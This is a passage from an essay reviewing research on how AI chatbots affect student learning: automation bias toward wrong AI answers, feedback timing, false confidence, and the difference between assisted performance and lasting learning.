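Supporters answer that good help is temporary. Teachers call this scaffolding, which is support that fits what the learner needs, shrinks as she improves, and passes responsibility over to her. Chan warns that scaffolds which do not fade can become "crutches". But a tool needs information about what the student can already do to reduce its help at the right moment. Tutoring systems model the learner for this purpose, whereas Bauer and colleagues found that general chatbots had little memory of a learner's progress. Developers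 can add memory, but a chatbot that remembers everything about Ruth may still give her the whole function when she asks. Even if the school's tutor refuses, she can open another one. The supporters' argument is therefore much stronger for a tool that a school has chosen and built into a course than for whatever students have on their phones.

### The view that use decides

From the 1980s, the education researcher Richard Clark maintained that only the teaching affects learning, not the medium that delivers it. Robert Kozma replied that some media make new kinds of teaching possible. In *ChatGPT in Education*, Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues extend this debate to AI, arguing that researchers often fail to separate the tool from the teaching method, which can make an effect impossible to interpret. Their example is the meta-analysis of 69 studies that reported g = 0.7. If one class gets ChatGPT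 and extra exercises while the other gets neither, the exercises may explain the whole difference.

Bauer and colleagues offer a way to keep such comparisons apart. They name four effects that AI can have on learning, each measured against what students would otherwise have done:

- Inversion: the tool should have deepened students' thinking, but they lean on it, process the material less and learn less. Ruth's class has to design a function and she pastes one in.
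- Substitution: AI does a job that a teacher or another medium did before, and students think about as deeply as they did then. An AI-generated lecture video replaces a recorded one. Students learn about the same amount, though the school may save time or money.
- Augmentation: the task stays the same but students get more support with it, such as hints on a failed attempt where they previously had none.
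- Redefinition: AI makes a more demanding task practical. Instead of reading a chapter on lists, Ruth explains deletion to a simulated beginner who keeps misunderstanding.

The last three come from SAMR, an earlier scheme for classroom technology. Bauer and colleagues kept these three levels, which a large synthesis of meta-analyses had supported. They dropped SAMR's third level, modification, and added inversion to account for early findings on ChatGPT. They combined this with ICAP, which ranks learning activities by how much thinking they involve. Passive listening ranks lowest, followed by active work such as underlining, constructive work that produces something new, and interactive work in which people build ideas together.

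The scheme is useful because it names effects rather than tools, and the same kind of tool can have different effects depending on what it replaces. In meta-analyses, tutoring systems made no significant difference compared with a human tutor, which is substitution. They brought medium to large gains compared with studying alone without support, which is augmentation. The gains were small to medium compared with lectures or reading, and Bauer and colleagues class this as redefinition because students had moved to deeper work. People who emphasize loss and people who emphasize support disagree partly because they assume different baselines. The first group pictures a student who would have struggled productively without the feedback, and the second pictures one who would have been stuck.

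Rummel, Nachtigall and Panadero (2026) make a similar case in *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook*, comparing AI to a kitchen machine that weighs, chops, cooks and guides its owner through recipes step by step. Someone who only follows the steps gets a meal but learns little about cooking. A person who already cooks starts to change the recipes, and an expert may use the machine to try dishes that were too much trouble before. Rummel and colleagues place students' uses of AI on the same scale, from submitting a chatbot's essay unchanged, through checking and revising it, to arguing with the chatbot. In their account, even submitting the essay unchanged may help a student with a language barrier take part, or free time for harder work.

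Changing a recipe takes some knowledge of cooking, and revising AI-written text may likewise take some knowledge of writing. Rummel and colleagues cite a study in which novice writers revised AI-written text only superficially, while more experienced writers revised it more thoroughly. If using AI well depends on knowing the subject, beginners can't follow advice to use it well until they have learned what they came to learn.

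A critic can go further and call the whole view empty because no result could count against it. Any gain in learning can be explained by students using the tool well, and any loss by their using it badly. Inversion is open to this criticism because Bauer and colleagues define it partly by the drop in learning that it should explain.

Researchers can avoid this problem by classifying the use before anyone sees the scores. With ICAP, they can code students' requests as passive or constructive, as Jin and colleagues did, and then test whether the constructive group learns more. An experimenter can also fix the use in advance. Brcic and Frljic rely on a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues in which the same model harmed later exam scores when it behaved like an ordinary chatbot, but did almost no harm when it withheld answers. From this and other work, they derive a testable rule that students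 should not use AI for their first hard attempt or the final check, but may use it with limits in between. They consider the tool misplaced if it makes the task feel effortless. This warning sign needs careful interpretation because, as they acknowledge, effort spent on formatting or looking things up also teaches nothing.

### Assisted performance and learning

All three views depend on distinguishing assisted performance from learning, as Yan and colleagues do. Bauer and colleagues allow that better work with AI may be an early sign of learning, but a researcher has to show that the improvement persists without the AI to demonstrate learning. *It's Not the Tool, It's the Task* (2026) calls this requirement the withdrawal condition. It proposes physics lessons in which students make their own observations and predictions before consulting AI, but leaves open whether they will still be able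 to explain the physics unaided.

Lodge and Loble think the distinction between performance and learning explains most of the conflict in the literature, with favorable studies having measured performance and unfavorable ones learning. Their explanation depends on where one draws the line between the two. They classify a trial of an AI physics tutor by Kestin and colleagues as a short-term success in performance. Brcic and Frljic cite the same trial as showing more than twice the learning of a strong active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of only listening.

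It helps to separate three scores: one with the tool open, one without it soon after the lesson, and one without it some weeks later. The first is weak evidence of learning. A good score on the second shows that the student took something in, which is more than assisted performance but less than the lasting change that Yan and colleagues mean by learning. The third shows whether the student retained it. To detect false confidence, students' predictions can be compared with either unaided score, as long as students know which test they are predicting.

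For some tasks, the unaided score may not matter if students will have AI for the rest of their lives. Bauer and colleagues accept that at work it can be desirable for people to move from doing a task to supervising a system that does it better. But they argue that students need to know a subject to judge an AI's answers about it. Lodge and Loble agree, and add that being able to look up a fact doesn't make it part of what a person reasons with. The first argument becomes somewhat weaker as chatbots make fewer mistakes, but the second still holds because Ruth's next course will assume that she can think about lists without asking what they are.

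The table lists what each view predicts. Each view's proponents make some of these predictions themselves, and the others follow from the mechanism they describe.

| | Loss | Support | Use decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of errors | Students check less the more they use AI, and more wrong answers get through | Students catch more of their own errors, which outweighs the odd wrong answer from the tool | Many wrong answers get through when students ask first, fewer when they have made an attempt |
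| Confidence | Rises above unaided scores | Moves closer to unaided scores | Too high after answers on request, more accurate after feedback on an attempt |
| Self-regulation | Weakens over months of use | Improves, and lasts if the help fades | Weakens if the tool plans and checks, improves if it gets the student to do so |
| Who is affected | Beginners and poor self-regulators lose most | Students with the least help now gain most | Students who know enough to use the tool well gain; beginners need guidance |
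| Whether design can fix it | Only if the tool withholds answers and no easier one is at hand | Yes, with prompts and hints that fade | Yes, if it changes what students do |

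## Do learners accept wrong AI answers?

A student shows automation bias in the strict sense only if she accepts an error she could have caught. Researchers test for it by making a system give wrong output at chosen moments and counting how often people act on it. Psychologists began doing this with cockpit aids in the 1990s and have since done it with chatbots, but most participants were not trying to learn anything.

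### The cockpit experiments

In Skitka's simulated flights, students with a monitoring aid followed most of its wrong recommendations, and almost a quarter followed all six. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both omission and commission.

Training and experience do not remove the problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots used displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators would confirm an engine fire. When the alert system gave a false fire warning, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other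 signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to remember seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. If students do the same, some will sincerely but wrongly report on a questionnaire that they checked the chatbot's answer.

One proposed remedy was to make people answer for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues tried this with professional pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this came from a post hoc analysis, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Accountability seems to have worked better on students. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification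 task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the experimenters had made them accountable. Perhaps the experiment added little for pilots because they already answer for their decisions at work, whereas student volunteers normally have little at stake.

Skitka also tried instruction, in a second experiment with 144 students. Students told that they could verify the aid's recommendations followed 3.84 of six wrong ones on average. Those told that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. The notices under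 many chatbots warning that they can make mistakes resemble the "Verify" label more than the lesson about errors.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, applied the same method to chatbots. In three experiments with hypotheses filed in advance, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

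Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Each answer came with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a university laboratory, about a third of them without a chatbot. The others consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% of the ones for which it had the right answer and 32% of the ones for which it had the wrong answer.

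The figure of 80% overstates the harm, because the planted errors were mistakes that people often make by themselves. It is more useful to ask how many right answers the chatbot spoiled. Its wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles, including the 47% on which people never opened it. If an unopened chatbot has no effect, the whole loss came from the other 53%:

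right answers lost per 100 consultations = 14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27

Out of 100 people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, about 80 followed it, but only about 27 would otherwise have answered correctly. Most of the others who followed it would have been wrong anyway.

Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every case in which someone followed a wrong answer. But their data don't show how people arrived at their answers, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing would look the same as someone who copied the number without reading the explanation.

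After the first experiment, people who had the chatbot also reported higher confidence, averaging 77% against 65% for the others. If right and wrong answers were equally common, people with the chatbot were correct on about 51% of puzzles. Their bias, meaning confidence minus accuracy, was then +0.26, compared with +0.20 for people without it. The chatbot therefore added to overconfidence, but about half of the rise in confidence matched a real rise in scores.

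In the third experiment, 450 online participants rated their confidence after each answer. Their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since a rating ten points higher was associated with 22% higher odds of being correct.

In the same experiment, about half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong rather than more suspicious of all advice. Immediate feedback on their answers coincided with less automation bias, but Shaw and Nave gave the feedback and the money together, so either could have caused the improvement. Even with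 both, participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

The second experiment tested the effect of time pressure, which students with deadlines also face, by giving some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with a planted error was 12% under time pressure and 20% without it. Time pressure also lowered accuracy among people who worked without a chatbot.

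### The "I don't know" study

People can avoid giving a wrong answer by saying "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) covers five experiments with 3,132 online adults. Constantin (2026), covering the paper for The Next Web in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that AI advice cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures are accurate but come from different experiments. The "I don't know" figures come from a replication of the first experiment. The accuracy figures pool three later experiments, only one of which measured confidence.

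It is sensible to follow an AI that is usually right, so Marcoccia and colleagues wanted one that was almost always wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, which people rarely describe online and a language model may have to guess. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of these questions wrong. For example, it answered that Monica drives a Fiat 500 in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, when she drives a Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also got Monica's car wrong, but they were frequently right on the other five questions. The fall from 27% to 9% therefore measures the effect of wrong advice on people and does not show how they would do with a stronger chatbot.

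The table gives the share of questions on which people said they did not know or left a blank.

| Study | What set it apart | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | People could ask a live model | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | Asking brought up a recorded wrong answer | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | People also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | Payment reminder on every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
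| 4 | The AI's answer appeared unasked | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The paid groups in Studies 2 to 4 are more informative because, without money at stake, there is no penalty for a wrong guess and answering is reasonable. These groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, people with the AI got 17% right, declined 2%, and got 81% wrong, losing about 38 cents over six questions. People without it got 33% right, declined 21%, and lost about 8 cents.

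Money made people more careful. In Study 3, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with the AI rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues connect this with an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their reliance on automated aids. But even the paid groups declined far less often with the AI than without it.

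People with the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so it didn't only supply answers to questions they would have left blank. Some must have dropped answers they would otherwise have got right. The scoring may exaggerate this effect. Marcoccia and colleagues accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle, so a person working alone could score with a vague guess, while one who copied "Fiat 500" from the AI presumably scored nothing.

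In Study 2, participants' confidence far exceeded their accuracy when they used the AI. Without AI or money at stake, average confidence was 30% and accuracy was 28%, a bias of +0.02. With the AI, confidence was 76% and accuracy was 10%, a bias of +0.66. The participants who used the AI were rating answers they had just given with its help, so the result does not show how much they thought they themselves knew about the films.

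Most participants probably remembered the films faintly or not at all, so they could not catch the errors as Skitka's students could by looking at their gauges. But they knew they were unsure, and they could say so. A beginner using a chatbot is often in the same position, so the study is relevant to education even though it took place outside it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would give up answering "I don't know" as readily if the AI were usually right.

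### What students do

Few of the people in these experiments were trying to learn the subject. Skitka's undergraduates took part for course credit and did not need to learn to fly. Shaw and Nave recruited partly through a university laboratory and partly online, and Marcoccia and colleagues recruited entirely online. None of these participants faced an exam on the material or had another reason to remember the answers. Students may check AI answers more because they have a grade at stake, or less because the subject is new to them.

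Krupp and colleagues (2023), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, gave physics exercises to students with a background in the subject, 27 of whom could use ChatGPT and 12 a search engine. Nearly half of the solutions produced with ChatGPT were wrong but believed correct by the students. Students pasted in text for 42% of ChatGPT queries but only 4% of search engine queries. The errors were ChatGPT's own, which makes the study realistic, but the model was poor at physics, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The habit of pasting in the question may well have lasted longer than the errors.

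A more recent study had almost the opposite result. Shodunke and Olayemi (2026), in *Trust and Cognitive Shifts*, asked 21 engineering undergraduates open-ended questions, such as whether people can genuinely understand infinity. The students wrote their own answers, then saw one from the AI tool they trusted most and could revise theirs. They made two revisions in 45 opportunities.

The students' apparent independence may mean that committing to an answer first protects them from copying. But keeping their own answers doesn't show that they caught mistakes, because Shodunke and Olayemi did not plant errors and several of the questions had no single right answer. Keeping an answer was also easier than changing it. In an unsupervised online survey, a student who wants to finish will leave her answer alone if she has already written one, but may paste the chatbot's if she hasn't. The wish to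 save effort could therefore explain both results.

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues asked 59 student teachers to predict pupils' final grades from information such as earlier grades and absences. One group saw an AI's prediction before making their own, and the other predicted first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Those who predicted first were less confident, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Student teachers' trust in the AI dropped sharply when it disagreed with them, though the experimenters never revealed which prediction was right. Predicting first may therefore make people less confident without helping them spot the AI's errors. However, the sample was small, and people predicting a grade have little to check an AI's answer against.

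Researchers could run a stricter test with learners by planting errors in feedback on coursework and giving students a way to find them. For example, Ruth writes a delete function that works on filtered lists, and the chatbot tells her that it has a bug and offers a "corrected" version that fails. She could run both on a filtered list in under a minute. If she replaces her working code without testing both, that is automation bias in the strict sense. It would also be worse than copying an answer to a problem she had not tried, because she would be giving up a correct answer.

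### When the AI is usually right

Shaw and Nave made their chatbot wrong half the time, which is far more often than current models get such puzzles wrong. Their results can be used to estimate how people would score with a better one. If the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, then:

accuracy (%) = 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

When *p* is about 0.36, this equals the 45.8% that people scored alone. Above that, people do better on average with the chatbot, even though they readily follow it when it is wrong. At *p* = 0.95, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, and probably more, since people are likely to consult a reliable chatbot more often.

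Better models can also lead people to check less and still leave them with fewer errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 out of 100 answers wrong and a student catches half of the errors, so she accepts five wrong answers. If a later version gets only one wrong and she has stopped checking, she accepts one.

The remaining errors are likely to be harder to notice. Developers tend to fix obvious mistakes first, and the rest are written as fluently as correct answers. They may also occur mostly in difficult material, where learners have the least knowledge to check them against.

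AI feedback can mislead a student even when its correction is right. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI tools for language learning. A student who writes the wrong past form of a verb may not know the form, may have misunderstood the context, or may have overlooked subject-verb agreement, and each cause calls for different teaching. If an AI corrects the verb but explains the mistake wrongly, the student will see that the new sentence is right and have no reason to doubt the explanation. An AI can also approve a job application that has perfect grammar but is much too informal.

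Knight and colleagues list failures like these from a preliminary test of leading models, but give no error rate. A single rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because corrections and diagnoses could differ widely in accuracy, and teachers may disagree about the diagnosis. The test also covers only single replies, whereas in a long conversation one wrong diagnosis can affect everything that follows. Learners are the most exposed to these failures and the least equipped to recognize them, so no one can tell from user complaints how common the failures are.

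As errors become rarer, most of the harm comes from correct answers that students accept without learning anything from them. Shaw and Nave's results give an idea of the scale. Right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, and people consulted it on 54.4% of the puzzles where it was right. By the same calculation as before, the person would otherwise have got the puzzle wrong in about 46 of every 100 of these consultations.

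If a student consults a chatbot that is right 99% of the time on 100 homework problems, she would hand in correct answers to about 46 that she could not do herself. On average, she would get 0.3 problems wrong that she would have gotten right without it. She may learn from some of the 46 if she works through the explanations, but Shaw and Nave did not measure whether their participants learned anything from the problems that AI helped them get right.

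## Does immediate feedback create false confidence?

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who were told after each puzzle whether their answer was right, and who earned money for right answers, rejected about twice as much of the chatbot's bad advice as other participants. This would be surprising if immediate feedback created false confidence. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, by Žnidarič and colleagues, follows Goyal in linking false confidence to immediate feedback, but soon afterwards cites syntheses that name a lack of feedback as one reason people evaluate themselves so shallowly.

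Both statements can be true, because "immediate feedback" can mean either feedback on an attempt or an answer on request. If speed causes overconfidence, both kinds of feedback should produce it. If overconfidence comes from looking at an answer that the student did not produce, only answers on request should cause it, even if the chatbot takes an hour to reply.

### Feedback sooner or later

Psychologists have compared immediate and delayed feedback for decades, mostly on work that learners had already attempted. Kulik and Kulik (1988), in *Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning*, reviewed 53 of these studies and found that the better timing depended on the setting. Students usually learned more from immediate feedback when the studies used real classroom quizzes and course material. In experiments where people answered the same test questions twice, they usually learned more from delayed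 feedback.

Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) ran two experiments in *The effect of type and timing of feedback on learning from multiple-choice tests*. People read 12 short passages on general-knowledge topics and took a multiple-choice test with six options per question. They got feedback either right after an answer or later. On a final test that required them to recall the answers, they did better after delayed feedback. It made no difference whether the experimenters showed the correct option or let people keep choosing until they found it.

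Butler and colleagues attribute the advantage of delayed feedback to spacing. Someone who sees the answer a while after the question is in effect studying the material a second time, and people remember more when they spread out their studying. A delay also brings the feedback closer to the final test, which leaves less time to forget it. This may account for part of the advantage unless the experimenters keep the interval between feedback and test the same for everyone.

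Mullet, Butler and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments in a university engineering course, described in *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences to receive feedback immediately*. Students did weekly homework and received feedback either right after the deadline or a week later. They did better on new exam problems about the same concepts when feedback was delayed, yet they reported that immediate feedback had helped them most.

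Those students misjudged their own learning in the direction the reviews would predict. But a student can be wrong about which schedule suits her and still know roughly what mark she will get. Also, "immediate" feedback in that course arrived at the homework deadline, so a student who finished three days early waited three days for it. Both groups had slow feedback compared with what a chatbot gives.

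Research on feedback from software is more relevant here. Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen (2015) pooled 70 effects from 40 studies in *Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes*, and found smaller benefits when feedback was delayed. Immediate feedback looked better for simple material and delayed feedback for harder material, but the difference was not statistically significant. The content of the feedback mattered more than its timing. Explanations had an average effect size of 0.49, giving the correct answer 0.32, and telling students only whether they were right 0.05.

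*Locus of Feedback Control in Computer-Based Tutoring* (Corbett and Anderson, 2001) compared several versions of a tutoring program for the programming language Lisp. One version intervened at every error, while others only flagged errors or gave feedback only when the student asked for it. Students using the version that intervened immediately finished the exercises fastest and did about as well on later tests as students using the other tutoring versions.

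The pattern makes some sense. In Butler and colleagues' experiments, a wrong answer about one passage did not affect the next question, so delaying feedback did no harm and added a second study session. In programming, students build on what they have already written, so a mistake can carry over into later code while they wait for feedback.

All of these researchers mainly studied how much people learned. Faster feedback can help or hurt learning, depending on the task, but it could improve learning and still leave students overconfident, or impair learning without leaving them overconfident. The timing research alone therefore cannot show how speed affects confidence.

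### What a failed attempt should do to confidence

Suppose Ruth has written her own delete function and, before testing it, thinks there is an 80% chance that she understands deletion. If she does understand it, her function will pass a test on a filtered list 90% of the time. If she doesn't, it will still pass 30% of the time, by luck or because she has imitated an example. Her function fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

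P(understands | fails) = (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.36

Her confidence should fall from 80% to 36%. Had the function passed, it should have risen to 92%.

If the chatbot writes the function instead and it passes, Ruth has learned that the chatbot can write a delete function. The function would have passed just as often whether or not she understood it, so her confidence in her own understanding should stay at 80% unless she has also studied the code.

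The same arithmetic applies to a class. Imagine 100 students who are all 80% sure that they understand deletion, when only 50 of them do. If they all write and test a function, 60 will pass and 40 will fail. If each student revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, average confidence falls to about 70%. That is still too high, but a second exercise would lower it further. If they all paste in the chatbot's function instead, the average stays at 80%.

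This calculation doesn't depend on speed, so a verdict justifies the same revision whether it arrives now or next week. But if it arrives next week, Ruth spends the week deciding what to study based on the wrong number.

There is evidence that people use feedback to correct both their answers and their confidence, though they do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. In *Correcting a metacognitive error* (2008), Butler, Karpicke and Roediger asked people general-knowledge questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer. Seeing the correct answer helped people fix their mistakes. It also doubled how often they later remembered correct answers they had been unsure of. In *Errors committed with high confidence are hypercorrected* (2001), Butterfield and Metcalfe found that people were more likely to correct an error after feedback if they had been confident in it.

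Feedback also seems to limit how much an AI's confidence affects people's own. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgments followed an AI system's expressed confidence, and stayed higher after the AI was no longer present. Immediate feedback reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

A student can still dismiss the evidence. Ruth may blame the failure on a typo or an unfair test. If the feedback includes a corrected function, seeing the code work may also restore her confidence before she has shown that she can fix anything herself.

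### An answer in view

*Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study* (Koriat and Bjork, 2005) explains why the working code might have this effect. People expect to be able to produce an answer later because they can see it now, which is called foresight bias. In the experiments, people studied pairs of words and predicted how likely they were to recall the second word when later shown only the first. They were especially overconfident when the second word brings the first to mind but the first seldom brings the second to mind.

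In the pair "cat – kitten", for example, "kitten" makes most people think of "cat", so the two words look firmly connected when they appear together. But "cat" on its own is more likely to make people think of "dog". Someone studying the pair feels the strong link from "kitten" to "cat", but on the test they have to recall "kitten" from "cat".

Asking a chatbot for help with code can recreate this situation. Ruth asks how to delete a task from a filtered list, and the chatbot tells her to give every task an identification number and delete by that number instead of by position. The answer fits her question so well that it seems obvious. Two weeks later, she faces the same problem in an empty file and thinks of the task's position on the screen. Seeing the answer made its connection to the question clear, but the question alone does not remind her of the answer.

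Trying to answer first should protect the student from false confidence, because she then faces the question without help, as she will in the test. In a follow-up, *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations that enhance learners' sensitivity to retrieval conditions at test* (2006), Koriat and Bjork found that people became less prone to the illusion after a round of study and testing.

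The word-pair results may not apply to chatbots. Koriat and Bjork's participants were trying to memorize words and knew that a test was coming, whereas Ruth may only want to finish her assignment and not think about what she knows. A chatbot also gives reasons, which can help her reconstruct an answer she has forgotten, or may simply impress her. Koch cites a study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This finding is about people's confidence in the AI, though, not in their own knowledge.

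How much this matters depends on what students ask for. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 500 conversations between students and AI tools, most from tools that teachers had set up to ask guiding questions or give hints. Students mainly used the tools to extract answers. Where the tools were optional, students used them mostly around deadlines, and 59% of a semester's interactions fell in a single exam week. Where a course encouraged students to use an AI assistant throughout, they often pasted in the assignment questions word for word. Students may therefore use a tutor to get answers much of the time, even if its designers describe it as a source of instant feedback.

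### Confidence in work done with AI

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that writers on this subject cite most often. In Study 1, 246 adults in the United States attempted 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had to send ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, at least one message about each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many they had solved with its help.

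Participants solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 for a large group in earlier research who had worked alone. They thought they had solved 16.5, overestimating their scores by about as much as they had outscored the earlier group, between three and four points. Nobody scored above 16, so the average estimate was higher than any participant's actual score.

Koch presents these results as evidence that AI widens the gap between self-assessment and performance. Study 1 offers some support for this, but only through its comparison with participants in someone else's research. In Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues also recruited a group without AI and promised everyone extra money for accurate estimates.

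| Study 2 | Solved, out of 20 | Estimated | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the study, people with ChatGPT and people without it overestimated their scores by practically the same amount. Those with ChatGPT were more confident, but their scores were higher by the same amount. They were also about as good as the others at telling which of their answers were right. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it.

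Everyone who used ChatGPT was estimating an assisted score, but a student preparing for an exam needs to know how they would do without help. Fernandes and colleagues also asked the participants in Study 1 how many problems they could solve without AI. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the task, so working on twenty problems with ChatGPT did not raise their opinion of their own ability. That opinion was probably already too high, given that the earlier group had solved 9.5.

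Participants' misjudgment seems to have been mostly about ChatGPT. After the task, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved almost 18 of the 20 problems, but it actually averaged 13.7. Anyone who believed their guess and copied ChatGPT's answers would naturally expect a score of 17. If the model had solved nearly all of the problems, an estimate of 17 would have been too low.

Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so self-rated understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Self-rated understanding was not related to how well participants did. Some participants may have had a high opinion of themselves in general, which would raise both their ratings of their understanding and their estimates of their scores.

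Attempting a problem before consulting AI may not be enough to prevent false confidence. Fernandes and colleagues grouped participants by how they described using ChatGPT. Those who had worked out their own answers and used it to check them estimated their scores no more accurately than those who had pasted in the problem and trusted the reply. But ChatGPT was wrong on about a third of these problems, so its feedback will often have supported a wrong answer or contradicted a right one. An attempt can make confidence more accurate only if the feedback on it is reliable, and Ruth's test on a filtered list is far more reliable than GPT-4o's feedback was.

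### Confidence in learning

Studies in which people learned something with AI and then judged how much they knew are a better test of false confidence in education. Their results are mixed.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people in five groups practiced with or without AI and predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, every group underestimated its scores. People without AI did so by 0.93 questions, and people with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant, but the gap of 0.40 between these two would be just large enough to count as significant if taken alone. The assistant may therefore have raised people's confidence slightly relative to their scores, which would have made their predictions more accurate.

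*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the fullest evidence against the reviews' claim. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. All students then took a short test without any help. About a week later, they returned for a longer test and a second essay, again without help. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and almost none looked anything up in between.

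Students who could not use AI averaged 56.3% on the first test. Those who could scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 SD. A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. These averages include the roughly 30% of students who had access to AI but did not use it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

Both figures warrant caution. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and excluding rule-breakers lowers the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on how rule-breaking is defined. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but a gain as large as the one found there would occur about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. Still, these averages show no sign that AI prevented students from learning.

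Using AI did not make students feel that they knew more, either. On a scale from 0 to 10, students without AI rated their knowledge at 1.6 before the session and 4.8 after it. Students with AI gave almost the same ratings, though they did better on the test and said they enjoyed the work more. If a pleasant, easy session made students think they had learned a lot, the students with AI should have given higher ratings.

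After the test in the second session, the students estimated their scores and how they would have done in the other group. Both groups were underconfident, guessing they had got about 37% or 38% right when the average was 51%. Students who had been allowed to use AI thought it had raised their scores by 3.0 points, close to the real effect of 3.9. Students who had not been allowed to use it thought it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points.

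The group without AI made this large error about AI. These students were probably familiar with chatbots, since more than 80% of students at the college used AI. Perhaps they were thinking of the marks they get in ordinary courses when AI helps with the work, and had rarely compared those marks with what they could do unaided a week later. The other students had just made that comparison. But 3.0 is an average, so it could be nearly right even if most individual students were far off, some too high and others too low.

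Contractor and Reyes also read the conversations to see how students used ChatGPT. About 61% of the users had it explain things or otherwise work with them, which amounts to tutoring. Another 9% delegated the work to it, and 27% did both. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of AI | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
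|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Delegating | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

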